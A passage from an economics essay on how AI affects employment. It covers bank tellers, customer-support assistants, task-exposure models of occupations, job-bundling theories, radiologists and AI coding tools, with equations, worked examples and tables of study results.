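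Bessen concludes that these changes preserved teller jobs. According to the economics website econlife (2015), the number of US tellers rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000. But Bessen's urban figures imply a small decline. Tellers per branch fell by 35 per cent and the number of branches rose by 43 per cent, which together reduce the number of tellers by 7 per cent. The number of branches would have had to rise by 54 per cent to keep the total unchanged. The national count covers different years and includes rural branches, so both sets of figures can be right. Even so, the number of tellers grew much more slowly than total US employment.

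ATMs were also not the only reason banks opened new branches. Over the same period, states and then Congress lifted limits on where banks could open them. Banks would have opened some of those branches without ATMs, so the 43 per cent rise does not measure how strongly they responded to lower costs.

The number of tellers began to fall around 2010. A Vanguard economist writing in Fortune (2026) points out that ATMs automated a task, whereas mobile banking largely automated the whole trip to the bank. In 2007, 36 per cent of customers said they banked mainly at a branch. By 2025 only 9 per cent did. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, many depositors found that they did not need a local bank, and branch closures increased sharply, especially at large banks. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30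 per cent since 2010 and job postings by almost two-thirds.

Mobile banking reduced demand for branch visits without making tellers any faster. Customers could deposit cheques by phone, so they had less reason to visit a branch, however cheaply the bank could provide the visit. An elasticity estimated in the 1990s would not have predicted this, because it measures how demand responds to a lower price when the alternatives stay the same. Someone who studied only ATMs and branches up to 2004 could have explained that period correctly and still made a wrong forecast for the next 20 years.

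The number of bank tellers will probably keep falling. In *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a 13 per cent fall by 2035. It expects there to be fewer branches. It also expects each branch to have fewer tellers, because video kiosks let one teller serve several locations and newer ATMs issue debit cards.

### Customer support

Companies use AI in customer support in two ways, which resemble the ATM and the mobile phone. An assistant suggests replies to a human agent, who can then deal with each customer faster. A chatbot answers customers itself, so fewer of them reach an agent. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, customers first talk to a chatbot and can go on to a person if it doesn't solve their problem.

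*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on AI assistants. It covers 5,172 support agents for a company that sells business software, which gave its agents an AI assistant at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 per cent, while the most experienced gained little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

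In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment with Alibaba's customer service agents. Agents with an AI assistant finished chats sooner and received higher ratings from customers. Customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so there is no sign that better answers reduced the number of enquiries. Among the best agents, ratings fell and more customers came back when the agents had the assistant. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant.

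A support agent who resolves 15 per cent more issues an hour spends 13 per cent less time on each. If the number of issues stays the same, the company needs 13 per cent fewer agent hours. To keep all its agents busy, it needs 15 per cent more issues. Customers don't usually pay for support, so the extra work would have to come from companies that start to offer live chat, shorten their queues or answer questions they used to ignore.

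Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that fewer new agents quit once they had the assistant. A company could then hire fewer people and still keep the same number of agents. They state that their study was not designed to show effects on total employment or wages. Employers might hire more beginners, who now become productive sooner, or they might adopt systems that replace agents altogether.

Call-centre employment worldwide is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other white-collar employment. After ChatGPT appeared, it stalled or fell while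 other white-collar employment kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring is an unlikely explanation.

In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 per cent, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projects a further fall of 5 per cent between 2025 and 2035 and cites automation as the reason. The term covers self-service systems and mobile apps in general, many of which are older than generative AI.

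In the Philippines, by contrast, where call centres are a major employer, employment in the contact-centre and business process segment grew by about 3.7 per cent in 2025. The segment added about 60,000 workers to reach 1.68 million, the economist J.C. Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Lower costs may have attracted clients, as the demand argument predicts. But Punongbayan points out that hiring might have been stronger without automation, and that firms can cut some positions while adding others.

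AI may also have made it easier to move support work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some support for this: the assistant they studied improved agents' English, particularly outside the United States. If so, some of the growth in Manila would be jobs that left richer countries, and employment could rise there while falling worldwide.

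The 15 per cent gain and the 5.3 per cent decline do not establish that some agents lost their jobs because AI made agents more productive. The gain comes from one company's agents, while the decline comes from call centres all over the world, with no record of which ones adopted AI or when. Chatbots that keep customers from reaching agents could have caused the decline even if assistants had no effect on employment. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many enquiries customers made, how many a chatbot settled, and what clients paid for the rest.

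## When AI affects some of a job's tasks more than others

A chatbot that answers customers can do most of a support agent's work, while software that files expense reports does a small part of many people's jobs. The previous section's rule, which compares the substitution and demand elasticities, doesn't distinguish between these cases. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which AI can improve greatly at one task and not at all at another, and tests it on 2010–2023 data from listed US companies. It finds that an occupation shrinks more when AI covers more of its work on average, but that, for the same average, it shrinks less when AI's effect is concentrated in a few tasks.

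### From a task to the whole economy

The model starts with a single task, such as drafting a report, which people and AI can both do. "AI" means software for that task, so it can get cheaper or better at drafting without changing anything else. Tasks combine into an occupation's output, occupations into a firm's output, and firms into the economy's. Each step has its own elasticity of substitution.

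| Step | Elasticity | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI produce a task | ν | How readily a firm replaces people with AI in that task |
| Tasks form an occupation's output | ψ | How readily more of one task makes up for less of another |
| Occupations form a firm's output | χ | How readily a firm uses one occupation's work in place of another's |
| Firms form the economy's output | θ | How readily customers switch between firms' products |

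Some of these letters had other meanings in the previous section. Here ν corresponds to Carpena and Galle's σ, and χ corresponds to their ψ.

All four steps use the same kind of formula. For an occupation's output, Y, it is:

Y = [Σ α_j^(1/ψ) × y_j^((ψ−1)/ψ)]^(ψ/(ψ−1))

The output of task j is y_j, and its weight is α_j. If ψ is below 1, the tasks complement each other, so extra drafts are worth little unless someone checks them.

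Workers first choose a job, and employment in a job rises by ζ per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its pay. They then divide their time among the job's tasks. A worker who spends a share h_j of her time on task j supplies α_j^β × h_j^(1−β) of useful labour to it, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, doubling the hours on a task raises its useful labour by only 41 per cent. Hours are almost as useful in one task as in another when β is close to 0, but as β approaches 1, moving hours between tasks barely changes the useful labour each task receives.

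### The employment equation

Let ε_j be the fall in the log of AI's price for task j, after adjusting for quality. An ε of 0.2 means that AI for that task becomes about 18 per cent cheaper. For an occupation in a given firm, the model gives:

Change in log employment ≈ ζη_m × m + (ζη_o² ÷ 2β) × C + firm spillovers + aggregate spillovers

Mean exposure, m, is the average improvement across the job's tasks. Concentration, C, is the variance of the improvements around that average. With a_j as each task's share of the total weight:

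m = Σ a_j ε_j

C = Σ a_j (ε_j − m)²

The effect of mean exposure depends on η_m, where s is capital's share of the cost of a task:

η_m = −s(ν − χ) ÷ [ζ + νs + χ(1 − s)]

This is negative if ν is larger than χ, which is the previous section's rule applied inside a firm.

The effect of concentration depends on η_o:

η_o = −sβ(ν − ψ) ÷ [(1 − β) + β(νs + ψ(1 − s))]

Because the equation squares η_o, concentration can never reduce employment. If AI improves only at drafting, an hour of human drafting is worth less, but an analyst can spend some of that time checking instead. Her pay falls by less than it would if AI had improved equally at both tasks, so fewer analysts leave.

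Firm spillovers come from lower costs and new products. Lower costs raise demand for all the firm's occupations if θ is larger than χ, meaning customers switch to a cheaper firm more readily than the firm switches between occupations. Aggregate spillovers are changes that affect every firm, such as higher total spending.

The equation is an approximation for a job whose tasks all start with the same pay and the same mix of labour and capital. Hampole and colleagues show that mean exposure and concentration also summarise the effect on a job in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, where automation moves the boundary between the tasks people do and the tasks machines do.

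### Two improvements with the same average

Suppose Ruth's job consisted only of drafting and checking, with equal weight and 20 hours a week for each. At her company, AI improves by 0.2 at both tasks. At a rival, it improves by 0.4 at drafting and not at all at checking. The mean improvement is 0.2 at both companies. Concentration is 0 at Ruth's company and 0.04 at the rival, because each of the rival's tasks is 0.2 away from the mean and 0.2 squared is 0.04.

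To illustrate the model, Hampole and colleagues set ν to 3, χ to 2, ψ to 0.5, ζ to 1 and β to 0.5. If capital also accounts for half the cost of each task, η_m is about −0.14 and η_o about −0.45. Leaving out both kinds of spillover, the equations give:

| | Improvements of (0.2, 0.2) | Improvements of (0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of mean exposure on employment | −2.86% | −2.86% |
| Effect of concentration on employment | 0 | +0.83% |
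| Total | −2.86% | −2.03% |
| Each analyst's weekly hours of drafting | 20 | about 16 |
| Each analyst's weekly hours of checking | 20 | about 24 |

Concentration offsets a little under a third of the loss here. It matters more for large improvements, because the effect of the mean grows in proportion to the size of the improvement, while the effect of concentration grows with the square of that size. If AI for drafting became about 75 per cent cheaper and AI for checking did not change, the two effects would cancel. The approximation is rough for a change that large, but Hampole and colleagues also solved the model exactly and found that employment can rise when improvements are large and concentrated enough.

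### Finding AI in résumés

To test the model, Hampole and colleagues needed to know what each company used AI for. They searched about 58 million LinkedIn profiles from the data company Revelio Labs for people who built or installed AI systems. A language model then extracted the purpose of each system from the person's job description. One JPMorgan employee, for example, had worked on models that forecast risk and fraud in car, card and home lending. The search found more than a million AI applications across all employers.

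The researchers then matched the applications to the roughly 20,000 tasks in O\*NET. Software turned each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers counted an application and a task as a match if they were among the most similar 5 per cent of all pairs. The closest match for the JPMorgan system was a credit analyst's task, preparing reports on the risk of lending money.

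A task's exposure at a company is the share of the company's AI applications that match it. If four of a bank's 20 AI applications match a task, the task's exposure there is 0.2. For each occupation, Hampole and colleagues computed the mean and variance of these shares, giving more weight to tasks that O\*NET rates as important. They then multiplied both by log(1 + N), where N is the company's number of AI applications, to give higher values to companies that use AI heavily. This follows the model only loosely, because doubling log(1 + N) doubles measured concentration, while doubling every improvement in the model quadruples concentration.

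Unlike the exposure scores in the first section, this measure differs between companies and from year to year, so an accountant at JPMorgan can have a different exposure from one at Walmart. It also tracks adoption fairly well. Across industries and company sizes, the share of firms with at least one AI résumé has a correlation of about 0.9 with the share that report using AI in a Census Bureau survey.

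Its main weakness is that it misses AI that companies buy. Ruth's insurer bought its drafting system, so it would count as a non-adopter unless it also employed someone to develop or adapt AI. Hampole and colleagues cite a survey in which 49 per cent of firms that used AI intensively did their own AI research and development. Those firms accounted for 77 per cent of employment at all intensive users.

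### The comparison and the instrument

The main comparison is between occupations in the same company and year, which removes the effects of anything that affects the whole company, such as a failed product. A stricter version also removes the effects of anything that affected an occupation across all companies that year.

Companies choose where to use AI. A bank that can't find enough credit analysts might build AI for that reason, and its analyst numbers might have fallen even without AI. Hampole and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that changes how much AI a company adopts and that they assume affects its employment only through that adoption. They based it on the universities where a company's staff had studied.

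AI specialists are scarce, and a company can hire them more easily if it already recruits from universities that produce many of them. BNY Mellon and State Street are similar financial companies, but BNY Mellon hired mainly from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while State Street hired mainly from those in New England. For each company, the researchers took the share of its 2005–2009 workforce that came from each university and multiplied it by the share of that university's graduates who later worked on AI at other companies. They added up the results to predict the company's share of AI staff. When the prediction is one percentage point higher, the actual share is about half a point higher.

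The instrument also uses the tasks that all other companies chose for AI in place of the company's own choices. The estimates therefore depend on whether occupations that AI affects everywhere shrank more at companies with better access to AI graduates.

### What happened to exposed tasks and jobs

Hampole and colleagues had no record of the hours spent on each task, so they looked at the skills employers asked for in 14 million job advertisements. When a task's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, the company mentioned the related skills about 2 per cent less over the next five years. This estimate compares tasks within the same occupation, company and year, after removing each task's trend across the economy. In advertisements for claims adjusters, for example, mentions of skills related to reviewing documents and investigating claims fell steeply.

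The effects on employment were larger. The table shows the change in an occupation's employment over five years, relative to other occupations in the same company.

| One standard deviation more of | Without the instrument | With the instrument | With the instrument, stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | −8.0% | −14.6% | −10.4% |
| Concentration | +1.9% | +7.5% | +7.5% |

Hampole and colleagues summarise the middle column as a fall of about 14.5 per cent in the occupation's share of the company's employment. If analysts were 20 per cent of the staff, their share would fall to about 17 per cent. At a company with 33 AI applications, the median number, one standard deviation of mean exposure is roughly the difference between an occupation whose tasks match none of the applications and one whose tasks match an average of four.

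The two measures have a correlation of about 0.67, so an occupation that is one standard deviation higher on mean exposure tends to be about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on concentration. The higher concentration would reduce the 14.6 per cent loss to a little under 10 per cent.

A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration offsets half of the loss from mean exposure when estimated with the instrument, but only a quarter without it. Hampole and colleagues attribute the gap to measurement error, which pushes estimates towards zero. This is plausible, because it is hard to measure how unevenly AI affects an occupation when a company has only a few AI applications. But the larger estimate is reliable only if the instrument is valid.

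### Pay levels and growing companies

Exposure to AI rises with pay until about the 90th percentile and then declines. Within companies, the average exposure of a job's tasks would alone have reduced employment in jobs at that pay level by about 2.8 per cent over five years, but the concentration of exposure in some tasks cut the loss to about 1.5 per cent. Employment in low-paid jobs rose by roughly 2 per cent. All these changes are relative to average growth.

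Companies that adopted AI also grew faster. In the instrumented estimates, one standard deviation more adoption raised five-year sales growth by 9.7 percentage points and employment growth by 6.8 points. Highly paid jobs are more common at these companies, so the companies' growth offset the losses in those jobs. Across all companies, AI barely changed employment in the middle 60 per cent of the pay distribution and raised it by about 3 per cent in the best-paid jobs.

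The three effects also differ by type of work. This table breaks down the estimated five-year change in employment for some broad groups.

| Occupation group | Mean exposure | Concentration | Employer's use of AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −9.8% | +5.9% | +1.7% | −2.2% |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6% | +2.5% | +2.8% | −1.3% |
| Management | −2.1% | +1.4% | +0.9% | +0.2% |
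| Office and administrative | +3.1% | −2.5% | +0.4% | +1.0% |
| Legal | +10.9% | −6.3% | +2.9% | +7.6% |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3% | −6.4% | −11.4% | −4.6% |

An occupation can lose employment share because of AI even if AI does none of its work. Cooks and waiters have a plus sign under mean exposure, which means that AI covers less of their work than average, but they lose share overall because their employers rarely adopt AI and so grow more slowly.

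These changes are all relative, and the method makes the gains and losses add up to zero. The statistical controls remove any effect shared by all companies in a given year, including any aggregate spillovers. The table would look the same if AI had raised or lowered total employment by 5 per cent.

Hampole and colleagues report in their introduction that AI exposure explains about 14 per cent of the variation in employment growth between occupations, but give 16 per cent in their conclusion. About half of the explained variation comes from the tasks in the occupation and half from how much its employers use AI. These percentages measure how well the estimates fit past growth, not the share of job losses caused by AI.

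The results may overstate the effect on the whole economy because they cover listed companies, which are larger than most and more likely to use AI. Professionals are also overrepresented on LinkedIn, but the results were similar after the researchers adjusted the mix of occupations to match official statistics.

### Do universities affect companies only through AI?

Universities that produce many AI specialists also tend to be prestigious and to train many other programmers and engineers. A company that hires from them may grow because its staff are good, whether or not it uses AI. Companies also hire mostly locally, as the two banks do, so the instrument partly reflects differences between regions. A boom around Boston could help State Street for reasons that have little to do with AI.

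Comparing occupations within a company avoids most of this, because a boom or a talented workforce affects the whole company. The comparison would be misleading only if something other than AI affected exposed occupations differently from others. For example, other employers near AI-producing universities might poach analysts more often than cleaners, or computing graduates might install ordinary software that replaces analysts.

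Hampole and colleagues tested these possibilities in two ways. First, they dropped the 50 universities with the most AI graduates, the 50 companies with the most AI staff, and all high-tech industries. Then, using all companies again, they controlled for a company's predicted access to computing and engineering graduates in general.

| One standard deviation more of | Main estimate | Without top universities, top companies and high-tech | With controls for other technical graduates |
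|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | −10.4% to −15.6% | −9.3% to −18.8% | −10.0% to −14.9% |
| Concentration | +7.5% to +9.1% | +4.4% to +11.3% | +9.2% to +13.7% |
| Company's use of AI | about +20% | +7.6% to +11.0% | +19% to +20% |

The ranges cover results from comparisons that use different controls. The figures in the last row are larger than the 6.8-point rise in company employment partly because they hold an occupation's own exposure fixed, while total employment includes the exposed jobs that shrank.

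The effects of mean exposure and concentration keep their signs in every test, so the finding that AI changes the mix of occupations within companies looks fairly solid. The effect of a company's use of AI falls by about half or more in the first test, though part of the drop may reflect which companies remain. But the best-paid jobs gain overall only because AI-using companies grow, so that gain is much less certain than the loss within companies.

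### Does similar wording mean that AI replaces the work?

The approach assumes that AI replaces people in tasks whose descriptions resemble descriptions of what AI does. The fall in skill mentions is only indirect evidence for this, because employers might also stop listing a skill when everyone has it or when they have a new name for it.

Some matches also look wrong. JPMorgan's fraud-detection systems match a financial specialist's task of researching or evaluating new fraud-detection technologies, but a bank that builds more of these systems may well need more of that work. Hampole and colleagues exclude the most obvious case, computer and mathematical occupations, which account for about half of the people building AI. They reason that AI probably complements this work because someone has to build and maintain it. The negative effect of mean exposure is therefore an average over the remaining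 occupations, and it may combine large losses in some tasks with gains in others.

In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used a similar method over a much longer period, with patents in place of AI applications. They asked a language model with web search to list the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, and counted a task as exposed if its description closely resembled new patents. For example, a 1915 patent for a calculating machine matched an accountant's task of preparing financial statements. They acknowledge that such a machine could help accountants rather than replace them.

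They then separated exposure by type of task. Occupations whose manual tasks were exposed lost employment throughout the period after 1910. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with job gains between 1910 and 1970, but with losses between 1960 and 2020. Exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that technology complemented cognitive work until computers began to replace some of it. Researchers can therefore use similar wording to identify which tasks a technology affects, but they need data from the period in question to tell whether people gain or lose.

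### A century and a half of patents

Across all periods and tasks, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern that the study of AI found. An occupation whose mean exposure was one standard deviation higher grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade. Having that exposure one standard deviation more concentrated raised growth by 6 to 7 points. For example, automatic telephone exchanges took over most of an operator's work, whereas an 1883 sewing-machine patent was relevant to only some of a tailor's.

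Liu and colleagues also used earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology as an instrument to predict new patents, so that the prediction would not depend on the labour market for the affected occupations. Breakthroughs in one field often lead to patents in another, as advances in information storage did for computing in the 1980s and 1990s. The results hardly changed with this instrument.

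The evidence here is weaker for concentration than for mean exposure. When Liu and colleagues controlled for how much of an occupation's work was manual or cognitive, the estimated effect of mean exposure shrank modestly, while that of concentration fell sharply and became imprecise. The concentration measure may partly have reflected the difference between manual and office work. Neither measure had a clear effect between 1880 and 1920, when the census was also changing how it defined occupations.

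The language model's task lists are another possible source of error. They resemble official job descriptions from 1940, 1980 and 2010, but no comparable descriptions exist to check the lists for the 19th century. Training data about a trade's later history may also influence how the model describes the trade's early tasks.

Concentration seems to have helped younger workers most. Liu and colleagues followed age groups over ten years and found that one standard deviation more concentration raised employment by about 15 points among people aged 16 to 25 at the start, and by about 7 points among those aged 46 to 65. Younger workers may find it easier to move into the tasks that technology has not affected.

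### Tools that cover most of a job

Hampole and colleagues measured employment growth over five years, using data that end in 2023. The companies in their employment estimates had therefore adopted the AI in question by 2018, which was four years before ChatGPT appeared and more than four years after some of them began adopting it. Much of this AI forecast sales, scored credit risks or detected fraud. Hampole and colleagues expect the same mechanisms to apply to generative AI, but they warn that their totals may not, because generative AI affects different tasks.

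The model gives one reason for caution. If a tool improves by one unit at a share p of a job's equally important tasks and not at all at the rest, mean exposure is p and concentration is p(1 − p).

| Share of tasks the tool covers | Mean exposure | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.09 |

A tool that covers 90 per cent of a job gives it nine times the mean exposure of a tool that covers 10 per cent, but the exposure is no more concentrated. Early AI mostly handled narrow tasks, which left workers plenty of other work to move to. If generative AI can draft, check, summarise and answer questions, an analyst has fewer other tasks to spend the saved hours on, and estimates from the earlier period would overstate the offset.

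Companies can now also adopt AI by subscribing to a chatbot, without hiring any AI specialists. As a result, it is harder to tell from employees' résumés which companies use AI, and access to AI graduates probably matters less for adoption.

Liu and colleagues used their version of the model to forecast AI's effects on different occupations. In their main scenario, AI can fully take on cognitive tasks that require less than a year of training or experience. Tasks that take one to five years to learn get half as much improvement, and those that take longer get none. On these assumptions, about a third of all tasks are exposed to AI. The scenario also assumes that AI's price falls by 14 per cent a year, the same rate as computer prices between 1984 and 2015. After ten years, AI would be more than 75 per cent cheaper.

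The model predicts that AI will shift demand towards occupations whose workers are less educated, lower paid and more often male. This would partly reverse the trend of the past century, when, by the paper's estimates, technology raised employment growth in the most educated fifth of occupations by about 1.1 percentage points a year relative to the least educated fifth. The predicted direction depends largely on the assumption that AI replaces cognitive work. If AI complemented that work instead, as technology seems to have done before the 1960s, demand could shift the other way.

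The forecast and the earlier results agree that highly paid jobs lose share inside a company, although the best-paid jobs gained about 3 per cent overall in the earlier results. They gained only because they were more common at companies that adopted AI and grew. That advantage would shrink if nearly every company used AI, and Liu and colleagues can't observe which companies adopt a technology.

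## Which jobs can be split into separate tasks

Accountants and bookkeeping clerks both reconcile ledgers, and software can do much of that work. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of US accountants and auditors to grow by 5 per cent in the decade to 2034 and the number of clerks to fall by 6 per cent. The economist Luis Garicano, who cites both forecasts in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, thinks software can easily take over the clerk's record-keeping. An accountant also interprets tax law for each client, signs the audit and is legally responsible for it.

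When AI does part of a job, workers can spend more time on the remaining tasks, but employers can also change which tasks the job includes. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this choice for a job with two tasks. AI can help a worker with one task while she still does both, or it can do that task alone and leave her the other. The paper calls the job a "weak bundle" if separating the tasks costs little and a "strong bundle" if it costs a lot.

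### What makes a job costly to split

CIO's *AI threatens jobs that can be ‘unbundled’* (2026) lists three obstacles to splitting up a job, drawn from a paper: the tasks may need shared context, doing one may make a person better at another, or one person may have to take responsibility for all of them.

In customer support, a call about a simple bug can reveal a much harder problem with the account, so the company can't always tell in advance which calls a chatbot could handle. Silicon Continent reports that Wu visited a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating routine from delicate work would mean switching between AI and people so often that coordination would cost too much.

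In programming, one task can make the next one easier. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) describes someone who spends half her time writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, she may debug it more slowly because she didn't write it. If debugging takes twice as long, she saves no time.

Liability reduces the time AI saves, even when AI does its part well. An accountant who signs an AI-drafted audit has to check the draft closely enough to take responsibility for it.

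### When splitting a job reduces employment

Garicano and colleagues conclude that AI narrows weak-bundle jobs, and that it replaces labour in them if demand for the product is inelastic enough. The effect on labour therefore depends on both the cost of splitting the job and the elasticity of demand.

Ruth's company again sells claims reports for $100, of which $60 is analysts' pay. The AI is free, wages stay the same and customers get the whole saving. Each report takes an analyst 100 minutes, 50 for drafting and 50 for checking. If AI helps with the drafting, drafting takes 20 minutes and the whole report takes 70. If AI drafts alone, the analyst spends 50 minutes checking, plus k minutes getting to know a claim she did not write up.

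The company splits the job if k is less than 20. If k is 30, a report would take 80 minutes, so analysts keep the drafting. If k is 5, it takes 55 minutes, and drafting leaves the job. With m as the new time per report divided by the old:

Employment after ÷ employment before = m × (0.4 + 0.6m)^(−ε)

| Demand elasticity (ε) | Analysts draft with AI's help (m = 0.7) | AI drafts alone (m = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
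| 0.5 | −23% | −36% |
| 1 | −15% | −25% |
| 2 | +4% | +3% |
| 2.5 | +15% | +21% |

Splitting the job leads to larger job losses when demand is inelastic and larger job gains when demand is very elastic. When tasks are hard to separate, a person still does the job, but the company may employ fewer people. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the company would employ almost a quarter fewer analysts even if the job weren't split.

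A weak-bundle occupation could therefore grow for years, then shrink once demand becomes inelastic. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* interprets the paper this way.

The strength of a bundle can also change. Better assistance lowers the 20 minutes and makes splitting less attractive, while AI that needs less supervision lowers k and makes splitting more attractive. In a July 2026 talk, Garicano compared these two kinds of AI to cruise control and self-driving cars (summarised in Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026). He argued that the real threat to workers is unbundling, because falling coordination costs could leave only "shells" of jobs.

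### How firms decide where one job ends

Two other theories explain why the tasks were in the same job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) ranks tasks by the expertise they need. A job's wage depends on the task that requires the most expertise, so a firm wastes money when a highly paid worker does simple work. But anyone else who takes over the simple work has to reconstruct what has already happened.

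Suppose a senior analyst earns $60 an hour and a junior $30, and a routine task takes either of them two hours. The task costs $120 if the senior does it. The junior's two hours cost $60, but if she also needs three hours to understand the case, the total is $150 and the senior keeps the task. If an AI summary cuts those three hours to one, the total falls to $90 and the task moves to the junior, which changes both jobs even though a person still does the task.

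In Gans's model, when AI takes over a task, the job splits if the machine has standardised interfaces that let people without knowledge of the case use it. If operating the machine requires the worker's own knowledge of the case, a job in the middle of the expertise ranking can become broader instead.

Gans also finds that gradual changes in technology can noticeably alter a job's tasks even though moving the boundary saves the firm very little. The saving is small because the firm had already put the boundary where a small move in either direction barely affected cost. A large change in job descriptions is therefore poor evidence of a large productivity gain.

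Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, arrange work by the order in which people do it. AI can perform several consecutive steps as a "chain", and a worker checks only the last one. If the check fails, AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is:

Time to prompt and check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each q is AI's chance of getting one step right. One of the paper's examples has three steps:

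| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step separately, a person does the first two by hand and uses AI for the third, for a total of 35.4 units of time. Giving all three to AI takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. AI then does step 2 even though a person is better at it, because a person doing that step would interrupt the chain.

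The same step can therefore stay with a person in one job and go to AI in another, depending on the steps around it. An earlier version of the paper by Demirer, Horton and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer prepares research, slides and examples in one block, which AI could do as a chain. A tutor does similar work in short pieces between exchanges with a student, so AI saves less time.

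The example assumes that the worker notices every failure by looking at the final output. AI fails step 2 in 70 per cent of attempts, so if the worker missed some of those failures, the firm would save time but produce lower-quality work.

In the short run of the model, jobs and wages are fixed, and the firm chooses only which steps AI does. In the long run, the firm can also regroup the steps into different jobs. A broad job costs more because the worker needs every skill it uses, while narrow jobs require more hand-offs between people. AI reduces the skill a broad job requires, but it can also make hand-offs easier, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Gans makes more definite predictions, but they depend on stated conditions, such as whether the machine has a standard interface.

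To test the chaining idea, Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores with records of Claude use. They took the order of steps from documented business processes and, for O\*NET occupations, from a language model. AI use clustered in consecutive steps more than expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did, and workflows with scattered exposed steps used less AI. These findings support the account of which steps AI performs, but they don't test the long-run account of job boundaries or any effect on employment.

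Both theories allow for sudden changes. In the chaining model, better AI may make little difference until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then several steps move to AI at once. Little change in the first few years after a firm adopts AI would therefore be weak evidence about what happens later.

### How a senior job can survive without the junior one

In Gans's model, a strong bundle can protect the most expert job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. Suppose a junior lawyer spends ten hours reviewing documents at $50 an hour, and a partner spends an hour at $200 briefing her and checking the result. The review costs $700. If AI can do the review and the partner still spends an hour on briefing and checking, the cost falls to $200. The partner's job barely changes, but the firm no longer needs the junior for this work.

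If the AI instead needed several hours of supervision that a junior could provide, the firm might keep her to run it. Her job depends on whether operating the AI takes knowledge that only the partner has.

Strong bundles are therefore only partly reassuring. In his article, Garicano was replying to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Garicano rejects that forecast but accepts that AI is disrupting junior career paths. An accountant who signs audits may well have a strong bundle, but a trainee who prepares the schedules for her probably does not. If firms stop training juniors, they may run short of experienced people later, even if every senior job survives.

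### Radiologists

Radiology is the best-known candidate for a strong bundle. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the clinical record interprets a scan better than someone who sees only the image, according to Silicon Continent. The July talk at Markus' Academy noted that, ten years after Geoffrey Hinton's warning, radiology was one of the highest-paid medical specialties and had record hiring.

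A strong bundle would explain radiologists' high pay and record hiring, but so could an ageing population, which raises demand for scans. Hospitals may also keep radiologists because the software still needs supervision or because the law requires a doctor's signature. The number of AI products cleared for sale doesn't show how many scans radiologists read with AI or how much time it saves them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar hospitals before and after they adopted the software.

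Hospitals could also change which tasks belong to which job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a radiologist who classifies images and consults other doctors, while a technical specialist handles quality assurance and oversees the software. Once AI reads the images, the hospital might combine consultation and oversight in one clinical role, or leave consultation to a senior clinician and oversight to the specialist. In either case, the number of radiologists could stay the same, so counting them would not show most of the change.

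### Software developers

Software has much better data, because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. The study covered three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete an assigned task on their own.

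By 2026 many developers who seemed not to use AI may have been using it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on coding tools without AI. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
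|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

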